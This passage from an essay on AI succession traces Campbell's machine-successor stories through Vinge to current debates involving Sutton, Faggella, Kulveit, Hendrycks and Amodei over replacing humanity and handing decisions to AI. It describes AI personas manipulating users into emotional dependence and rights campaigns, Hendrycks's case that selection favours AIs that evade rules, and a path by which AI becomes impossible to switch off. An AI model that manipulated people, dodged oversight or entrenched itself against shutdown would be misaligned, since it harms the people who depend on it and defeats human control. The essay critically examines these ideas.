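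For Vinge there is a personal recollection, although it concerns Campbell the editor and not his stories of the 1930s. As a high-school senior in 1962, Vinge, in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, recalls, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. His younger sister told him that it sounded dull except for the part about an experimental chimpanzee. He wrote that part first, intending to return to the human hero once the chimpanzee had made him famous, and Campbell bought it for *Analog*, the new name of *Astounding*. It appeared in 1966 as *Bookworm, Run!*

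Vinge also proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Campbell replied, according to Vinge's account as quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation, "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The difficulty is that writers cannot think like a character far more intelligent than themselves. Vinge later said, in a remark reproduced in *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), that he had tried a simple extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". In his 1993 essay, he described the same difficulty as an "opaque wall across the future" that science fiction writers were the first to feel. The letter shows that Campbell put the problem to Vinge directly, but it does not prove that Campbell gave him the idea, since Vinge may have discovered the problem by trying to write the story.

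Campbell knew about it from experience. In *The Last Evolution* he had made the narrator F-2, a machine that its successors have far surpassed. The golden globe speaks only a few sentences, and in one of them it tells the Outsiders that its intelligence is beyond their comprehension.

Vinge does not include Campbell's stories in the sources he lists at the end of the essay. He cites Good's paper and *Mind Children*, as well as a good deal of fiction. He uses Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* as his example of the fantasies that writers once set millions of years in the future, though *Twilight* would have done as well. The list does include *Bookworm, Run!* and Frank Herbert's *Dune*, which both first appeared in Campbell's magazine, *Analog*, in the 1960s, while he was still its editor. Vinge cites *Dune* for its law against machines made in the likeness of the human mind.

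## The present debate over whether AI successors would be good

Moravec is no longer unusual in welcoming machine successors. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the symposium, told him he was brave to enter the room.

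The best-known supporter of AI succession is Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. He argued for it in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, and has done so again since. Elon Musk wrote in an October 2026 post that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system.

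In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile P. Torres, a critic of these ideas, argues that the term is misleading because many people in Silicon Valley who reject successionism still want posthumans to take over from the biological species, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Moravec's brain surgery would produce such posthumans. People who did not have the operation might see little difference between being succeeded by these posthumans and being succeeded by AI.

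### Machines as descendants

In 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or decide that "they're not us" and be horrified. He found it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice.

Patel answered that kinship is not enough, because Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to it. Sutton replied that most people have never had much say over who controls nuclear weapons or governments, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that a Russian tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming. He suggested teaching AIs to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, as parents teach their children without first settling what morality is.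 Sutton accepted this and added that any change should be voluntary. By then neither man was relying on kinship, and they were discussing the successors' values and how the successors would come to power.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already questioned the comparison with children in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He argues that people create corporations as well as children, and that an AI may turn out more like a corporation. Few people would be proud of an automated company that spread through the universe pursuing its equivalent of profit.

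*The Last Evolution* supports Patel and Christiano. F-2 and the white globe both descend from humanity, but F-2 promises to complete humanity's dreams, while the globe attacks its maker. The mobile brain in *The Metal Horde* descends from the Sirians in the same sense, and it kills nearly all of them. Roal could not take comfort in F-2's descent from humanity if F-2 did not also share his aims.

### Capability and better lives

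Sutton also asks people to take the universe's point of view instead of the human one. From there, he told Patel, AI looks like the fourth great stage, after stars, planets and life. He argued that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand their machines and can therefore change them faster. The claim about designers is doubtful for present-day AI, because engineers train neural networks rather than designing them part by part. Patel's own worry was that people are giving power to entities they don't fully understand.

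Even if Sutton is right about design, he has shown only that machines would be more capable. Like Sutton, Roal assumes that more capable means better, and he never asks whether the machines experience anything. The story's narrator, itself a machine, calls them happy and contented once.

Vox raises the objection that value is always value to someone. The universe has no point of view, so a new stage adds value only if someone in it benefits. Campbell's *Twilight* illustrates this with unthinking machines that keep an abandoned city in perfect order. The machines are more capable than the people who left, but if those people had died out and nobody else had come, it is hard to see who would have benefited from the city's gardens and music.

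For Faggella, a machine is a worthy successor to humanity only if it is conscious and keeps developing new powers. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, reports that Faggella calls what such a being carries forward "potentia", and thinks humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe something similar and now disagrees, but finds the arguments compelling. The curious machines of *Night*, which appear to be conscious but have nothing left to learn, could be a hard case for Faggella. He could reply that they are no longer worthy because they have stopped developing, but by then humanity has been gone for billions of years.

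It would also be hard to tell whether a machine met the standard. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Jan Kulveit, 2025) warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. Some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, have already persuaded people to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights. A more capable system would presumably be better at arguing that it was worthy, whether or not it was.

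If people could be certain that an AI was conscious and happier than any human, they would have a good reason to create it and treat it well, but not to let humanity die out, unless there was no room for both. Christiano separates these questions, since an AI might deserve moral consideration without being a good choice to inherit the universe. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 panel at which Sutton said that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical and that some might be more like citizens than tools. Christiano's distinction answers part of this, because citizens have rights but don't normally replace the other citizens.

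Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, defend a more limited position. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. But if something like climate change or an incurable virus were about to end humanity, they think it might be useful to plan a successor that could hand down that value. This position fits Roal's situation much better than his own theory does. With two people left alive, he has every reason to be glad that F-2 will carry something on, but no reason to add that it is better this way.

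### Inevitability

Sutton's third argument has four steps, as he gave them to Patel:

1. Humanity has no agreed view of how to run the world, and no organisation that can impose one.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will go beyond human-level intelligence to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports the same four claims from a speech that September. In *The future of AI*, a talk on 10 February 2026, he said that if AI is the inevitable next step in the universe's development, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

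The first and fourth steps are weaker than they look. Governments that disagree about most things still phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, so they can stop a technology without a common view of how to run the world. Few people would say that the most intelligent humans are now in charge, which weakens the fourth step. Sutton can reply that the gap between humans and superintelligence would be far wider than the gaps among humans, and more like the gap between humans and other animals, where the more intelligent species did gain power.

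At the 2023 panel, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is true only if extermination has to be deliberate, because humans have unintentionally driven many species extinct. Most of the extinctions in *Twilight* are also unintentional.

Patel accepts all four steps but doesn't find the conclusion comforting, since death is inevitable too and most people try to put it off. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from much the same competition as Sutton but reaches the opposite verdict. He argues that natural selection needs only three conditions, all of which AIs can meet: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Companies will copy the AIs that work best for them, and an AI told "don't get caught breaking the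 law" has more options than one told "don't break the law". Selection will therefore favour selfish AIs, by which he means ones that spread at the expense of humans, whether or not they intend to.

A small calculation, which is not Hendrycks's own, shows how this could happen. Suppose that 1 per cent of AIs follow the weaker rule and that companies copy them 10 per cent more often in each generation:

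ratio of weak-rule to strict-rule AIs after *n* generations = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.1ⁿ

If 1 per cent of AIs start with the weaker rule and spread 10 per cent faster, they make up about 54 per cent of the total after 50 generations and more than 99 per cent after 100. The result depends entirely on that advantage. If inspections and fines instead made lawbreaking AIs 10 per cent less attractive to companies, they would almost disappear. Hendrycks accepts this, and proposes regulation and institutions that encourage cooperation. He also says unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition altogether, but Sutton rules out such coordination in the first step of his argument.

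Campbell's stories differ in the same way. The invader in *The Metal Horde* won a fight among rival machines. In *The Last Evolution*, the machines cooperate, so none of them would gain by being less loyal than F-2.

Sutton allows that succession could go well or badly, and he could reply that people who accept it are better able to steer it. That is reasonable, but it gives people a reason to work on how succession goes rather than to celebrate it. His wish for change to be voluntary is also hard to reconcile with his view that humanity as a whole cannot refuse succession, since people can consent only if they are able to refuse.

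Nobody in *The Last Evolution* is asked whether machines should succeed humanity. Roal talks as if nature had always intended humanity to die out, but an invasion caused its end. The earlier fall in population is better evidence that this end was inevitable. The population halved about every 33 years between 2100 and 2500, and at that rate humanity would have died out in roughly another seven hundred years even without the Outsiders. But Campbell gives no cause for the decline, so the story leaves unclear whether the people of 2538 could have reversed it.

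### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit thinks that successionism is false and dangerous, but he mostly asks why people adopt it. Many AI developers know the argument that they may be creating something humans cannot control, but they also want to see themselves as good. A theory that humanity's replacement is noble or inevitable removes the conflict. He expects people to build such theories from existing ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, sympathy for digital minds and Moravec's "mind children". AIs may also spread milder versions.

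Readers of the post objected that anyone can explain away an opponent's belief like this. One pointed out that people might equally believe in AI catastrophe because they enjoy having secret, important knowledge. Kulveit replied that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any position about value. The objection is still a good one, because an idea can be both comforting and true. His case against successionism therefore has to rest on his separate arguments, including that most people want their own children to inherit the future and that replacing them would mean using force or trickery.

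Roal fits Kulveit's explanation closely. Almost as soon as he discovers that humanity is dead, he has a theory of why this is good. The human who writes the closing note comes to believe that machines are better after reading a record written by a machine, which fits another part of the explanation.

Kulveit quotes Moravec but does not mention Campbell. Sutton does not mention Campbell either when he discusses succession with Patel. Neither offers any evidence of Campbell's influence, though people in the debate may have read his stories.

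### Handing over decisions

In November 2026 a related dispute broke out among AI companies. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many other cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Supporters draw a comparison with self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer.

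Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Musk repeated his view that humans will be "like pet Labradors", which is close to Butler's comparison of humans to horses and dogs.

Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "absurd" to suggest he wants to surrender human free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI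 and free will* (Mills, 2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Amodei's earlier remarks do not contradict his reply, since most concern particular tasks. The exception is his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which suggests an economy where AIs distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. Distributing resources this way is closer to governing than to driving a car, although he presented it as one possibility and said the AIs' judgment could derive from human values. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams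 (2026) says that other Anthropic leaders have supported a handover much more explicitly.

Many of the people who expect a handover to AI do not seem to want one. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that people in the industry share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes one such person, an employee of a large AI lab who told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, only the best one he could still imagine, and much better than everyone dying. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz considers every alternative to a handover at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all.

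Letting AIs make decisions is different from being replaced by them. A population that lets AIs decide everything is still alive and might take the decisions back, as in *The Machine*, whereas in *The Last Evolution* almost nobody is left to do so. People can support handing over decisions and be horrified by replacement, which is apparently the view of the employee Teslo met. Hendrycks explains how the first could lead to the second. In his account, companies stop checking an AI's work after a year without mistakes, then give it vaguer goals and control of money and staff, until power grids and financial systems depend on it and nobody can safely switch it off.

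*The Machine* also tests Amodei's distinction between performing a task and governing. The Machine bans Tal Mason from flying, which is a life-critical activity, and it is probably right about the danger. But an AI that flies a plane for people who want a safe journey is performing a task, while one that stops Mason from flying his own plane is governing him. The argument from self-driving cars supports letting AI perform the task. It supports the ban only if safety matters more than Mason's freedom to take the risk, which accident statistics cannot settle.
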